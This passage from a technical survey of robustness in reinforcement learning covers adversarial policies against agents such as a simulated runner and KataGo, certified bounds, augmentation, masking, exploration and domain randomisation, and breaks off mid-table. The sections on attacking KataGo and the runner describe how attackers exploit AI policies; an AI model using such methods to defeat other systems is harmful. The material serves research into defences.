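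Liu and colleagues use the same idea to train robust victims. The attacker either learns a full best reply before each of the victim's updates or learns at a much higher rate than the victim. They prove that the victim's worst-case return, averaged over the training run, then approaches the best achievable worst-case return. Like the policy-gradient proof for tables described earlier, this proof applies only to finitely many states and actions and depends on how well the starting states cover the rest. In RoboSumo, where the proof does not apply, new attackers still scored lower against victims trained with this method than against victims trained by self-play.

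Retraining the victim against its attacker gave mixed results. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner this way, the adversary's share of wins fell to about 10%. To keep the runner from forgetting how to deal with normal blockers, they had to train it against both kinds of opponent, and even then the normal blocker won 57% of games. They then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original had. The new adversaries won by lying on the ground where the runner tripped over them. A body in the runner's path is a relevant physical obstacle, so the retraining may have removed the weakness to irrelevant postures while leaving another. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that more rounds of retraining might work.

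### Nine rounds of retraining in Go

Researchers have since tried the idea on a much larger scale in the board game Go. Go has discrete moves, and an opponent's stones are generally relevant, so results in Go can only suggest what would happen to a robot. But Go should be an easy case for a defender, because the best programs play far better than any human and an attacker can only place one stone at a time.

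*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then captures the ring. KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations, but the attack still worked when the search examined ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand and convincingly beat several superhuman programs. Novices can easily learn to defend against it.

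Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who from December 2022 had a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, begin from positions with such rings. The program stopped losing to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that made a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games against a network from May 2024 that searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker used no ring and instead got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. It won 91% of games against a slightly older network searching 512 positions per move, but did worse when the program searched more.

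For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The final program lost only a few percent of games to the earlier attackers. The last round's attacker, which trained after the final program, won 42% of games against it when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, not used in those rounds, won 81% when the program searched 512 positions per move. Training that attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program.

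The attacks varied in the shape of the stones inside the ring. According to Tseng and colleagues, this shape has little effect on the best way to play, and humans find all the variants about equally easy to handle. KataGo had learned to defend against some shapes but not others. Although the position itself matters, the shape is close to an irrelevant input, and KataGo had not learned to treat it as one after thousands of training games.

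The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which processes the board quite differently, but the program had the same weakness. With the network's design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely cause, because a program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself has little incentive to explore such positions.

These attacks take a lot of computation. The one that won 81% of games had needed about 500 days on a single graphics processor just to win more than 60% at a lower setting. The defences clearly increased the computation an attack needs, but did not remove the weakness.

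More recent work studies teams of cooperating policies, where it is harder to tell what causes a failure. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises an earlier attack in which the attacker takes over one member of the team. The other members may fail because the attacker misleads them or because they have lost a teammate. In the paper's experiments, making one member act at random greatly raised the failure rate. A test with masked observations, like the one with the runner, would separate the two explanations.

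### What a certificate would have to cover

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one, so a proof that no attack can succeed would be much more useful. Several kinds of proof exist, but most assume a limit on the size of the attacker's change, as in the pixel attacks described earlier. Recent work on attacks, such as *CIVA* (2026), still assumes such a limit.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved one of the clearest of these guarantees. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds fresh random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. The noise δₜ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ on each input. An attacker may add its own change εₜ at each step, and may base it on everything that has happened so far. The only restriction is on the total over the whole episode:

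√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B

Call an episode a success if its return is above some threshold. If the smoothed policy succeeds with probability at least p when nobody attacks, then under any such attack it succeeds with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.95, the guaranteed success rate is 74% if B = σ, 36% if B = 2σ, and 9% if B = 3σ.

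The guarantee applies to any network, and it allows individual actions to change as long as the episode still succeeds. This matters for continuous control, where almost any change to the input alters the torques slightly, so one cannot prove that every action stays exactly the same. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two video games and two simple control problems, one with continuous actions. In two of the four tasks, the smoothed policy's guaranteed performance under any permitted attack was higher than an unprotected policy's measured performance under one practical attack.

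To see what this means for the runner, suppose that the fallen blocker's 24 joint positions each differ by 0.5 from those of a harmless standing blocker, and that it stays down for 100 steps. The total change is

B = 0.5 · √(24 · 100) ≈ 24.5

To keep even the 74% guarantee, σ would also have to be 24.5, which is 49 times the change in any single joint position. The method adds this noise to all of the runner's inputs, including its joint angles. The runner could then no longer sense the position of its legs, so its success rate without an attack, p, would be close to zero and the guarantee would be useless. Longer episodes make this worse because B grows with the square root of the number of steps. Kumar and colleagues found the same limitation when they moved from a single point of Pong to a full game.

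A better analysis of the same method would not improve the guarantee much, because Kumar and colleagues construct a task in which an attacker achieves exactly the bound. A stronger guarantee would need assumptions about the particular game. One could add the noise only to the blocker's coordinates, so that the runner still observes its own body accurately. But that much noise would make the runner practically blind to the blocker, like the masked runner, which the blocker's posture can't mislead but which loses 78% of its games to a normal blocker.

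Other guarantees fail for the fallen blocker in similar ways. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, assume that a policy's action probabilities change by at most L times the change in the observation. This is a Lipschitz condition. They bound the additional safety cost, such as the cost of collisions, that an attacker can cause by changing the observation in one state by at most ε:

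2Lε · (pₛC + γC/(1 − γ))

Here C is the largest cost of a single step and pₛ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state next. With γ = 0.99, the bracket is between 99C and 100C, while the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100C. The bound is therefore uninformative once Lε is above about one half. Even a small ε can be dangerous in these problems, because the best permitted policy tends to use its whole cost allowance when unsafe behaviour earns more reward, leaving no margin.

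Verification enumerates the possible consequences of an attack. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, split the policy into one network that estimates the state from the observation and another that chooses an action from the estimate. They compute which estimates an attacker could produce by changing the observation by up to ε, and which actions could follow. They then simulate each of those actions and repeat the process from the resulting states. If no branch of this tree contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe against such changes over the simulated period. This guarantee covers crashes rather than average reward. But if an attacker can always choose between two actions, the tree has about a million branches after 20 steps. And if the permitted change is large enough to include a fallen opponent,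 the attacker may be able to induce nearly any action, in which case some branch will end in a crash.

One could instead limit how often the attacker acts, which would cover any posture it takes. For an opponent that the attacker controls only a fraction ε of the time, *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* proves that the victim's return changes by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and rewards are between 0 and 1. No return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if ε is less than (1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.99, the attacker would have to be in control less than 0.5% of the time, but the adversarial blocker was in control all the time.

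Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, limit how much return a policy can lose in becoming more robust. Their training method puts return first because a useless policy can be perfectly robust. Among the policies whose return is within a chosen tolerance of the best one found, it looks for the policy whose actions change least when random errors replace the true state with another. They prove that this method converges whenever the underlying learning algorithm does, though possibly only to a local optimum.

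In a grid world with moving obstacles, a standard PPO agent and an agent trained with this method both had an average return of 0.91 without errors. Random errors lowered it to 0.23 for the standard agent and 0.77 for the other. The test used the same type of errors as training. The method does not require errors to be small, so a designer could include fallen opponents among them. But it measures robustness as an average over the errors, and a policy with a high average may still fail on a particular one. The runner won more than 99% of the time against random and motionless opponents but still lost to the one posture that somebody had searched for.

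## Can a policy be trained to ignore what does not matter?

In the linear example, the weights on a constant background kept their random starting values because nothing in training depended on them. The most direct remedy is to vary the background during training and penalise the policy when its action changes too. Other methods infer from the rewards which inputs matter, or delete irrelevant objects from the image before it reaches the policy. Any of these methods can also teach a policy to ignore something it needs.

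### Altered copies of the image

The gripper's policy was a = −0.5x + w·u, where u is the difference between the background and its usual appearance. Suppose that each training step also uses an altered copy of the observation, with the same x but a random background u′ whose entries have mean zero and variance v. We can then add a consistency term to the loss:

λ · E[(a(x, u) − a(x, u′))²] = λv‖w‖²

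The gradient of this term is 2λvw, so every step shrinks w towards zero. This resembles weight decay, but it acts only on the background weights. It also works in the case where weight decay failed, when four inputs were copies of x and the policy spread its gain over x and the four copies. If the altered view replaces the copies with random numbers, the consistency term is zero only when the copies have no gain, so the whole gain of 0.5 has to go on x.

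A camera image does not come with a list of its background pixels, so designers usually alter the whole picture. Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024), in *MaDi*, use a common alteration called overlay, which blends each training image o with a random photograph p:

δ(o) = 0.5 · o + 0.5 · p

Overlay relies on the assumption that adding a half-transparent picture of a street or kitchen to an image does not change the right action. One of the methods tested, SVEA, uses overlay to train the critic, the network that estimates the return Q of an action. The critic trains on clean and altered images together, with the same target value for both. The actor, which chooses the actions, trains only on clean images but shares the critic's image-processing layers.

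Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Focus On What Matters*, write the consistency requirement as a separate loss:

E[(Q(f(τ(o)), a) − sg[Q(f(o), a)])²]

Here f is the network that encodes the image and τ is the alteration. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats the clean value as a constant, so the estimate for the altered image moves towards the clean one. A second term makes the network pick out the same foreground region in both images.

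The gains from augmentation are large. Grooten and colleagues trained agents on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with a plain background, then tested them with videos playing behind the simulated bodies. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm without augmentation, averaged 563 points out of 1,000, and SVEA averaged 845. With harder videos, which also hid the floor, SAC averaged 175 and SVEA averaged 481. The test videos did not overlap with the training photographs, but both put unrelated scenery into the image, so the SVEA agents had practised on roughly the right kind of change.

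Comparisons between individual methods are much less reliable, because two groups can report very different scores for the same method on the same task. SODA, which makes the encoded features of clean and altered images similar, scored 147 in Grooten and colleagues' runs and 924 in Zhang and colleagues' runs on a task where a two-legged figure has to stand, with the easier videos. For SAC on a task of swinging up a pole, the two groups report 782 and 175, respectively. Zhang and colleagues' own method beat the runner-up by 12 to 121 points on four tasks, which is small compared with these differences.

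### Merging states with the same future

Augmentation requires a designer to choose the alterations. Bisimulation instead defines from rewards and dynamics alone which differences between states matter. The bisimulation metric gives every pair of states a distance:

d(s, s′) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ · W(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)) ]

The first part is the difference in immediate reward, and the second compares the possible next states. The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average distance d between next states from s and next states from s′, over all ways of pairing them. The definition of d therefore uses d itself, but one can compute it by starting with d = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. The values converge because γ is below 1.

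If two states differ only in the poster, every action earns the same reward in both. The future of x does not depend on the poster, so we can pair each next state with one that has the same x. These pairs also differ only in irrelevant ways, so their distance is zero, and so is d. The result changes if the cup is on the left in one state and on the right in the other. Suppose the arm must first move down, which earns nothing in either state, and then close its gripper on the correct side for a reward of 1. The immediate rewards are equal, but d = γ. Two states therefore merge only if they have equal futures as well as equal immediate rewards.

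Merging states at distance zero is safe because the best achievable returns of two states never differ by more than their distance d. To use the metric with images, one trains an encoder on pairs of observations until the distance between their codes matches an estimate of the right-hand side.

If the poster affects the sponsor's bonus, the metric separates states with different posters, although the arm can ignore the poster. In practice, the metric can also merge states that the arm needs to tell apart. Until the arm first lifts the cup, all its recorded rewards are zero, so every estimated distance is zero, including the one between a cup on the left and a cup on the right. And if only the blue poster hung on the wall during training, nothing in the data makes the encoder give blue and green posters the same code, even though the metric specifies that it should.

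In *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, Senapati and Hanna (2026) tested one such method, CBM, which models rewards and dynamics and keeps only the inputs they depend on. With irrelevant variables added to the observations, CBM clearly outperformed unprotected SAC on running and walking tasks from the two groups its designers had used. Across a wider set of 12 tasks, it did considerably worse on average than a much simpler method that learns a mask from the ordinary training loss.

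### Learning a mask from the reward

Senapati and Hanna's mask multiplies each input by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1:

s̃ᵢ = σ(θᵢ) · sᵢ, where σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

Every θᵢ starts at zero, so every gate starts at one half. Gradient descent then trains the gates along with the other weights, using either the actor's loss or the critic's. When both losses trained a single mask, the agents earned almost no reward.

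The 12 tasks include walking, hopping, swimming and turning an object with a simulated finger. Agents received exact joint positions and speeds rather than images, plus 40 irrelevant numbers. Half of these were random noise, and the other half were fixed combinations of the agent's latest action. Senapati and Hanna tried three standard algorithms, with ten runs each. All three learned noticeably worse with the extra inputs, and the mask recovered much of the loss. The noise ranges and combinations used in testing were new but came from the same distributions as in training, so the results do not show what happens when an irrelevant input takes a value far outside its usual range.

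Part of the benefit is faster learning. Senapati and Hanna analyse a linear model that learns y = mx + c while receiving an irrelevant input d, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Because d averages 0.5, the model can use it in place of part of the constant c, and must later unlearn this. Their update equations imply that the slowest part of the error decays about 15 times more slowly than without d, even with unlimited data. A gate on d tends to close while d contributes too much to the prediction.

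However, the gates cannot help with the constant background in the linear example. The gradient for a gate is proportional to its input, so if uᵢ is always zero in training, the gate stays at one half. The gates also cannot separate x from inputs that copy it exactly, because all five receive the same signal. A mask that learns from reward can suppress only inputs whose variation caused errors during training.

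Results with images fit this. In MaDi, a small three-layer network called the Masker assigns every pixel a brightness between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the image by this mask before processing it. The Masker trains only on the critic's loss. That loss rises if the Masker darkens the cup, because the critic can no longer predict the return. Darkening the background makes the prediction easier, because the overlay photographs there vary the critic's input while the correct value stays the same. The table shows the average scores on the six tasks with the harder videos.

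| | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 175 | 183 |
| Overlay | 481 | 664 |

The mask adds 183 points on average with augmentation but is nearly useless without it. However, almost 40% of the total improvement comes from one task, catching a ball in a cup, and the score for walking fell slightly.

Grooten and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to point its camera at a red dot on a screen, then played videos behind the dot. Towards the end of each test, MaDi earned 0.74 points per step and SVEA 0.47. But MaDi also earned more on the plain screen, 1.95 against 1.18, so both kept just under 40% of their plain-screen reward. On this robot, the mask increased reward on both backgrounds but did not reduce the share lost when the videos played.

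### Deleting objects the instruction does not mention

A robot that follows verbal instructions can also use them to identify what matters. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* describes a filter, CGVD, that uses the instruction to edit the camera image without changing the policy.

CGVD extracts the spoon and the towel from the instruction "put spoon on towel". These and the robot form a protected set. A second set contains categories that may appear as clutter, such as spatulas, forks and knives. SAM 3, a model that outlines objects named in a text prompt, then finds both sets in the first camera frame.

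The outlines can be wrong, because a model asked to find a spoon may outline a spatula. CGVD therefore compares the confidence scores. In the paper's example, the spatula scores 0.6 as a spoon but 0.9 as a spatula, a difference of −0.3. This lowers its final score as a spoon to (1 − 0.3) · 0.6 = 0.42, so a real spoon should score higher. CGVD then removes the protected regions, with a safety margin, from the clutter regions. It fills the remaining clutter regions with a plausible background and pastes this over the live image for the rest of the episode.

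In a simulator with 18 spoon-like objects on the table, the filter raised π₀'s success rate from 43.0% to 77.5% over 200 episodes. The rate was 65.0% without the check for impostors, and 56.5% when a uniform colour replaced the realistic background. The result with the uniform colour suggests that the edited image must still resemble the policy's training images.

When the task was to put a carrot on a plate, however, policies with the filter consistently did worse than the same policies without it. The paper suggests that the surrounding objects helped them judge positions, or that the filled-in areas distorted the scene. If the first explanation is right, the clutter was relevant to these policies, even if an ideal one could do without it. The filter can also hide obstacles. If it removes a fork that lies between the gripper and the spoon from the image, the policy can no longer steer around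 it.

The paper discusses a softer alternative, Distracting Token Pruning, which suppresses internal image features that do not match the instruction. This leaves the image intact, but earlier layers may already have mixed the spoon's features with those of a similar object before the pruning happens.

### When a policy ignores too much

The same fault, over-invariance, can come from a consistency term. Suppose that the altered view of the gripper's observation mistakenly changes x as well as the background. The penalty then applies to the gain k on x, and the loss becomes, up to scaling,

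(k − 0.5)² + λk²

which is smallest at k = 0.5/(1 + λ). With λ = 4 the gain falls to 0.1, and the gripper closes only a tenth of the remaining distance per step. As λ grows, it stops responding to its own position. This policy would do very well on a test of irrelevant changes.

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, therefore train a policy to keep its actions the same under some changes to an observation and to alter them under others. Their method, PAIR-VLA, uses reinforcement learning to improve a vision-language-action model that has already learned from demonstrations. It constructs two altered views of each observation o.

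The first, o_keep, preserves the task. A mask m marks the pixels of the robot, the target object and the plate on which the object belongs, and everything else comes from a stored background image b:

o_keep = m · o + (1 − m) · b

The second view, o_alt, changes the task. The simulator shifts and rotates the target object at random and renders the scene again. With l as the instruction, the two additional losses are

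L_inv = E[ KL( π(· | o, l) ‖ sg[π(· | o_keep, l)] ) ]

L_sens = −E[ min( c, KL( π(· | o, l) ‖ sg[π(· | o_alt, l)] ) ) ]

and training minimises

L = L_PPO + αL_inv + βL_sens.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) here measures how much two probability distributions over actions differ. L_inv is smallest when the policy acts the same with a different background. L_sens falls as moving the target changes the policy's actions more, until the divergence reaches the limit c. Without that limit, the policy could keep lowering the loss by exaggerating its reactions.

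L_sens requires the action to change but does not specify how. In the gripper example, gains of 0.5 and −0.5 satisfy it equally well, although the second drives the gripper away from the target. The direction has to come from the task reward in L_PPO. A small shift of the target also does not always change the right action, for instance when the arm has already grasped the object. Requiring a change at such moments probably does little harm with the small limit that Peng and colleagues use for π₀.₅, c = 0.08. A policy with normally distributed actions reaches that limit when its mean shifts by 0.4 standard deviations.

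The method was tested in a simulator on the task of putting an object on a plate. Training used 16 table textures and one distractor at a time. The tests used new textures, new lighting, target positions outside the training area, or two to eight distractors, half of them new. The table gives the success rates of π₀.₅ in percent.

| Training | Texture | Lighting | Target position | Clutter | Average |
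|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 63.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 46.3 |
| With L_inv | 72.9 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| With L_sens | 64.0 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
| With both | 80.2 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 62.9 |

OpenVLA improved as well, from an average of 77.9% to 87.0%. The PPO baseline had also trained with varied textures and distractors, so variety alone does not explain the gain. PAIR-VLA adds the information that two particular images call for the same action.

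The experiment does not show over-invariance, however. If L_inv had made the policy less attentive to the target, success with new target positions should have dropped, but it rose by 11 points. L_sens should help most in this test, but it made no clear difference, alone or in combination. With 384 episodes per figure, a difference of three points can easily be chance. Over-invariance was likely avoided because the mask came from the simulator and was exact, so the invariance term never penalised a reaction to the target, and any policy that missed the target lost reward. The benefit of L_sens with new textures and lighting may also come partly from tuning. In a separate trial without L_sens, L_inv worked best with a weight of α = 1, but the full method for π₀.₅ used α = 4.

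A policy that chooses the same action after a change has not always ignored the change. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues made o_keep by moving the camera. The actions in this task are movements of the gripper, so the correct action stays the same, but the policy has to account for the new viewpoint to find it. Training covered camera rotations of up to 20 degrees. The method and PPO alone did equally well within that range, but at 28 degrees the method succeeded in 32.9% of trials and PPO alone in 20.6%.

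### What the theory covers

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, look for a general reason why such methods work. They split a policy into an encoder φ, which turns an image into a list of features, and a rule that turns features into actions. A distraction f turns each image s into f(s). Let ϱ be the largest resulting change in the features, ‖φ(f(s)) − φ(s)‖. If the physics and starting states stay the same, their bound for a fixed policy over steps 0 to T is

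|J_test − J_train| ≤ L_r · L_π · ϱ · (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ)

where L_π limits how fast the action can change with the features, and L_r how fast the reward can change with the action. Further terms cover changed physics, changed starting states and the limited number of training episodes. Of all these quantities, Lyu and colleagues argue, ϱ is the one that a designer can control, so training should make the features of clean and distracted images as similar as possible.

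A small ϱ is not enough, as Lyu and colleagues recognise, because an encoder that gives every image the same features has ϱ = 0 but leaves the policy unable to tell images apart. The gap can also be small when ϱ is large, since a policy may encode the poster's colour and then not use it. Lyu and colleagues write that the gap can only be small if ϱ is small, but this does not follow from an upper limit on the gap.

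A more serious limitation is that the proof compares the two sets of actions along a single sequence of states. But a different action leads to a different next state, and the errors can build up, as they did for the gripper. The bound therefore leaves out how a small reaction to an irrelevant input can become a large failure. Under the paper's assumptions, including this effect would add a term of the same form as the one for changed physics, and that term can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

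Lyu and colleagues compared six algorithms by replaying recorded episodes with new colours or video backgrounds. DrQ, which only shifts its training images by a few pixels, generally showed the largest changes in features and actions. The changes were small on most tasks for SODA, SVEA and PIE-G, which generalise better. This supports the link between stable features and robustness, but the replayed episodes keep the states fixed, as the proof does.

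Xie and colleagues' bound on the return depends on how much a change of rendering alters the policy's action probabilities. To reduce that sensitivity without designing any altered renderings, they propose mutual distillation. They train two agents at once, each on its own experience, and add to each agent's loss the divergence between its action probabilities and the other agent's. Suppose that in one agent's experience, coins lie to the right whenever the background is red, while the other agent has found coins on both sides. The first agent's habit of going right when the background is red then conflicts with the second agent's behaviour, and the added loss weakens that habit.

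Mutual distillation improved scores on new levels in all 16 Procgen video games. Doubling a single agent's network size, data per update and total training did not match it. Xie and colleagues also froze the image-processing layers of trained agents and trained only a new final layer. In Bigfish, one of the games, the resulting agent scored 22.7 on new levels with layers from mutual distillation and 0.2 with layers from ordinary PPO. Like the earlier Procgen results, these are only indirect evidence about continuous control.

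Because the two agents train on the same levels, both can learn a false cue that holds in every level, such as the coin always lying beside the right-hand wall. Making the agents agree will not remove that cue.

### Who decides what is irrelevant?

That limitation leads to the main objection to all these methods, which is that somebody must already know what is irrelevant. Overlay assumes that unrelated scenery does not matter. Zhang and colleagues' method needs a setting for how much of the image is foreground. PAIR-VLA needs the target's pixels to be identified, and CGVD needs a list of likely clutter. The training data cannot always supply this knowledge, as the vase example showed.

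One reply is that the reward already contains much of this knowledge. Nobody told Senapati and Hanna's agents which 40 inputs were irrelevant, yet the gates mostly ranked those inputs below the useful ones. This works only for inputs that varied in training, so a designer has to supply variation in the rest, as the failure of MaDi without overlay shows. Still, choosing a collection of photographs takes far less knowledge than labelling every pixel.

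A language instruction can identify the target even in a scene the robot has never encountered. "Put spoon on towel" specifies which object to pick up, but it doesn't mention a hot pan that the arm should avoid. A filter that treats everything unmentioned as clutter would hide the pan. CGVD deletes only the categories on its list, so someone has to decide whether to include pans.

Features learned from other images can also help. PIE-G, one of the more robust algorithms in Lyu and colleagues' comparison, uses an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This trains the encoder to recognise objects against many backgrounds, which is useful for a robot too. But the DINO features that Ortiz and colleagues tested did far worse than features learned from the task itself, so the benefit depends on the encoder and how the policy uses it.

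Designers may not need to list every irrelevant change, and the best evidence for this comes from PAIR-VLA. Its invariance term used only different backgrounds and the removal of distractors, with the lighting fixed throughout training, yet it raised success under new lighting from 28.5% to 44.6%. The policy transferred between fairly similar changes, since new textures and new lighting both alter colours and leave shapes unchanged. The result also comes from a single task in one simulator.

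## Does wider exploration in training help?

Image augmentation alters observations that the learner has already collected. Having the agent visit more states, or adding variation to the simulator, also widens the training distribution. Designers can vary what hangs on the simulated wall, including posters, but more exploration wouldn't add that variation because the arm can only reach the table.

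### Acting as randomly as the task allows

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a policy for being unpredictable. It maximises

E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α · H(π(· | sₜ)) ]

The entropy H is large when the policy spreads its probability over many actions, and α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. SAC, the baseline without augmentation in the last section, is an algorithm of this type. If two routes to the cup are equally good, a policy trained this way uses both, so it still succeeds sometimes after one is blocked.

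Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They consider an adversary who may change the dynamics and the reward within certain limits. To get a guarantee for a positive reward r over episodes of T steps, one has to train on a more pessimistic reward:

r̄ = (1/T) · log r + H(s′ | s, a)

If J̄ is the value of the maximum-entropy objective with this reward, the policy's expected return after the worst permitted change is at least T · exp(J̄). With finitely many actions, the limit on changes to the dynamics is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over an episode, so the guarantee for a more random policy covers larger changes. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that r̄ is hard to compute if some states have more random dynamics than others, and that only relatively large values of α make a policy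 robust.

In one experiment, a simulated robot inserts a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looks for the most damaging displacement of the hole. Policies from ordinary and maximum-entropy training both succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, and at larger displacements neither did.

The theorem applies to relevant changes such as a moved hole, not to the poster. If a green poster hangs on the wall from the start, the dynamics are the same as in training and only the starting state differs, but the theorem assumes the same starting state. The theorem measures a change by dividing each next state's probability in training by its probability after the change. In training the blue poster always stayed blue. If somebody swaps it for a green one during an episode, the probability that it stays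 blue at that step is zero, so the ratio is infinite and exceeds any finite limit.

The gripper example leads to the same conclusion. Random actions take the gripper to more positions x, but the background input u is still zero at every step, so training leaves the background weights unchanged. SAC's low scores in Grooten and colleagues' tests with background videos are consistent with this.

SAC is not reliably robust even to changes in dynamics. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues found that its return fell when they changed the friction or mass of simulated bodies. Training against an adversary that slightly shifts the state widened the range of tolerable changes for three of the five bodies. Stanton and colleagues kept α fixed at 0.2, which may be too low for the effect that Eysenbach and Levine describe.

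### Visiting states the task does not need

An agent can also explore more deliberately, by seeking out places it has rarely visited. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show why this might help later. Their agent crosses a grid of five by five cells, always starting in the same corner in training and in a different corner in the test. One version mostly takes the action it currently considers best and occasionally a random one. The other adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried:

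Q(s, a) + c · √(log t / N(s, a))

Here t is the number of steps so far and N(s, a) is how often the agent has taken action a in state s. Both versions quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, the version with the bonus reliably took the best route over 100 runs, while the version without it did much worse and varied widely.

The agents stored a separate value for every cell, so nothing they learned about one cell could carry over to a similar one. The bonus helped only because the explorer had already visited the cells it needed in the test. A new background is a harder case because no sequence of actions in training could lead to it. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) calls such states unreachable and gives a new background colour as its example.

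They nevertheless found that exploration can help with new colours. Their agent has to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid. Each of the four training tasks has its own background colour and starts on a different arm of the cross, so on the shortest routes the colour alone is enough to determine the correct action. An agent trained with PPO solved all four tasks but did not reliably reach the centre when the background had a new colour. Explore-Go begins every training episode with up to eight random steps, then continues with PPO from wherever the agent has ended up. The agent therefore sees every colour on every arm, and colour no longer predicts the correct action. Over 100 runs, Explore-Go did significantly better than PPO alone with the new colour.

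This worked because the training tasks already had different colours. To see why that matters, give the gripper a single background input u and the policy a = −kx + wu. The training data determine both k and w only if

E[x²] · E[u²] > (E[xu])²

If u is always proportional to x, the two sides are equal, and the learner can't tell which input matters. Exploration solves this by moving the gripper to other positions in front of the same background, which breaks the link between u and the correct action. But if the background never varies, then E[u²] = 0 and both sides are zero. More exploration doesn't help in that case, because it can't produce values of u that never occur in the environment.

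The gains are also less consistent in larger environments. On Procgen's 16 video games, Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on new ones. Explore-Go made no significant difference in 11 games, possibly helped in three and possibly hurt in two. In the three games where it seemed to help, objects other than the agent move on their own, so the scene changes even when the agent barely moves.

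More exploration can make generalisation worse. A later version of the work, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024), compares several ways of exploring a grid of four connected rooms. Agents were trained on 200 layouts and tested on 200 new ones. An agent that kept exploring throughout training visited more of the rooms than one using Explore-Go but generalised worse. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate value estimates. An agent estimates an action's value partly from the value of the next state, and while exploring it often leaves that state without trying the action its policy would choose there. Explore-Go discards the exploratory steps and trains only on what follows, so its estimates were more accurate.

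They also report improvements in continuous control, in tasks where a simulated finger turns an object or an arm reaches for a target. As in the four rooms, these tests mainly concern new starting positions and goals, which are relevant to the task. Wider exploration could still help indirectly with the poster. If a new poster causes the arm to stray slightly from its usual path, an arm that has practised in the surrounding positions is more likely to recover.

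People who give demonstrations can explore too. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes an experiment in which people steered a peg-inserting robot with some information withheld from them. They tried a wider range of rotations to make up for what they couldn't see. Policies that imitated them on three or four of the ten peg shapes did better on the remaining shapes than policies that imitated fully informed people.

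### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation adds variation that exploration can't provide. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a random setting ξ, which may include textures, lighting, friction or masses. Training maximises the average return E[J_ξ(π)] over these settings.

Suppose every episode gives the gripper a new random background, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance v. The background adds the error w·u to every action, so the gripper settles at x = 2w·u. The cost per step is then x², which averages

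4v‖w‖²

This has the same form as the consistency penalty in the last section, but it comes from the task itself, so it requires no separate loss. The learner reduces the background weights because they make the gripper miss its target.

Designers still have to decide what to vary, and Stanton and colleagues object that designers may not know what will change after deployment. Most methods keep the setting fixed throughout an episode, but *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) proposes changing it partway through. The arm could then practise with a poster that changes mid-grasp, if the method were applied to appearance.

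### Distractors in a learned simulator

Building a conventional simulator for every kitchen is expensive. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a world model, a network that has learned from robot videos to predict the next camera image from earlier images and the robot's actions. The policy, a version of OpenVLA-OFT, makes eight attempts at the task from each starting image, acting in the generated videos for up to 40 steps per attempt. A vision-language model judges whether each attempt succeeded. Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

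An episode needs only a starting image and an instruction, so distractors are easy to add. Sharma and colleagues used an image editor to insert irrelevant objects into some of the starting images, and began 10% of training episodes from these. They report that the resulting policy was the most robust on held-out images with distractors. The policy that had only imitated demonstrations was the least robust, and the one trained in the world model without distractors fell in between. They give no success rates for this test, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

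They do give success rates for the original tasks without the inserted objects:

| Training | Success in the world model |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 58 ± 4% |
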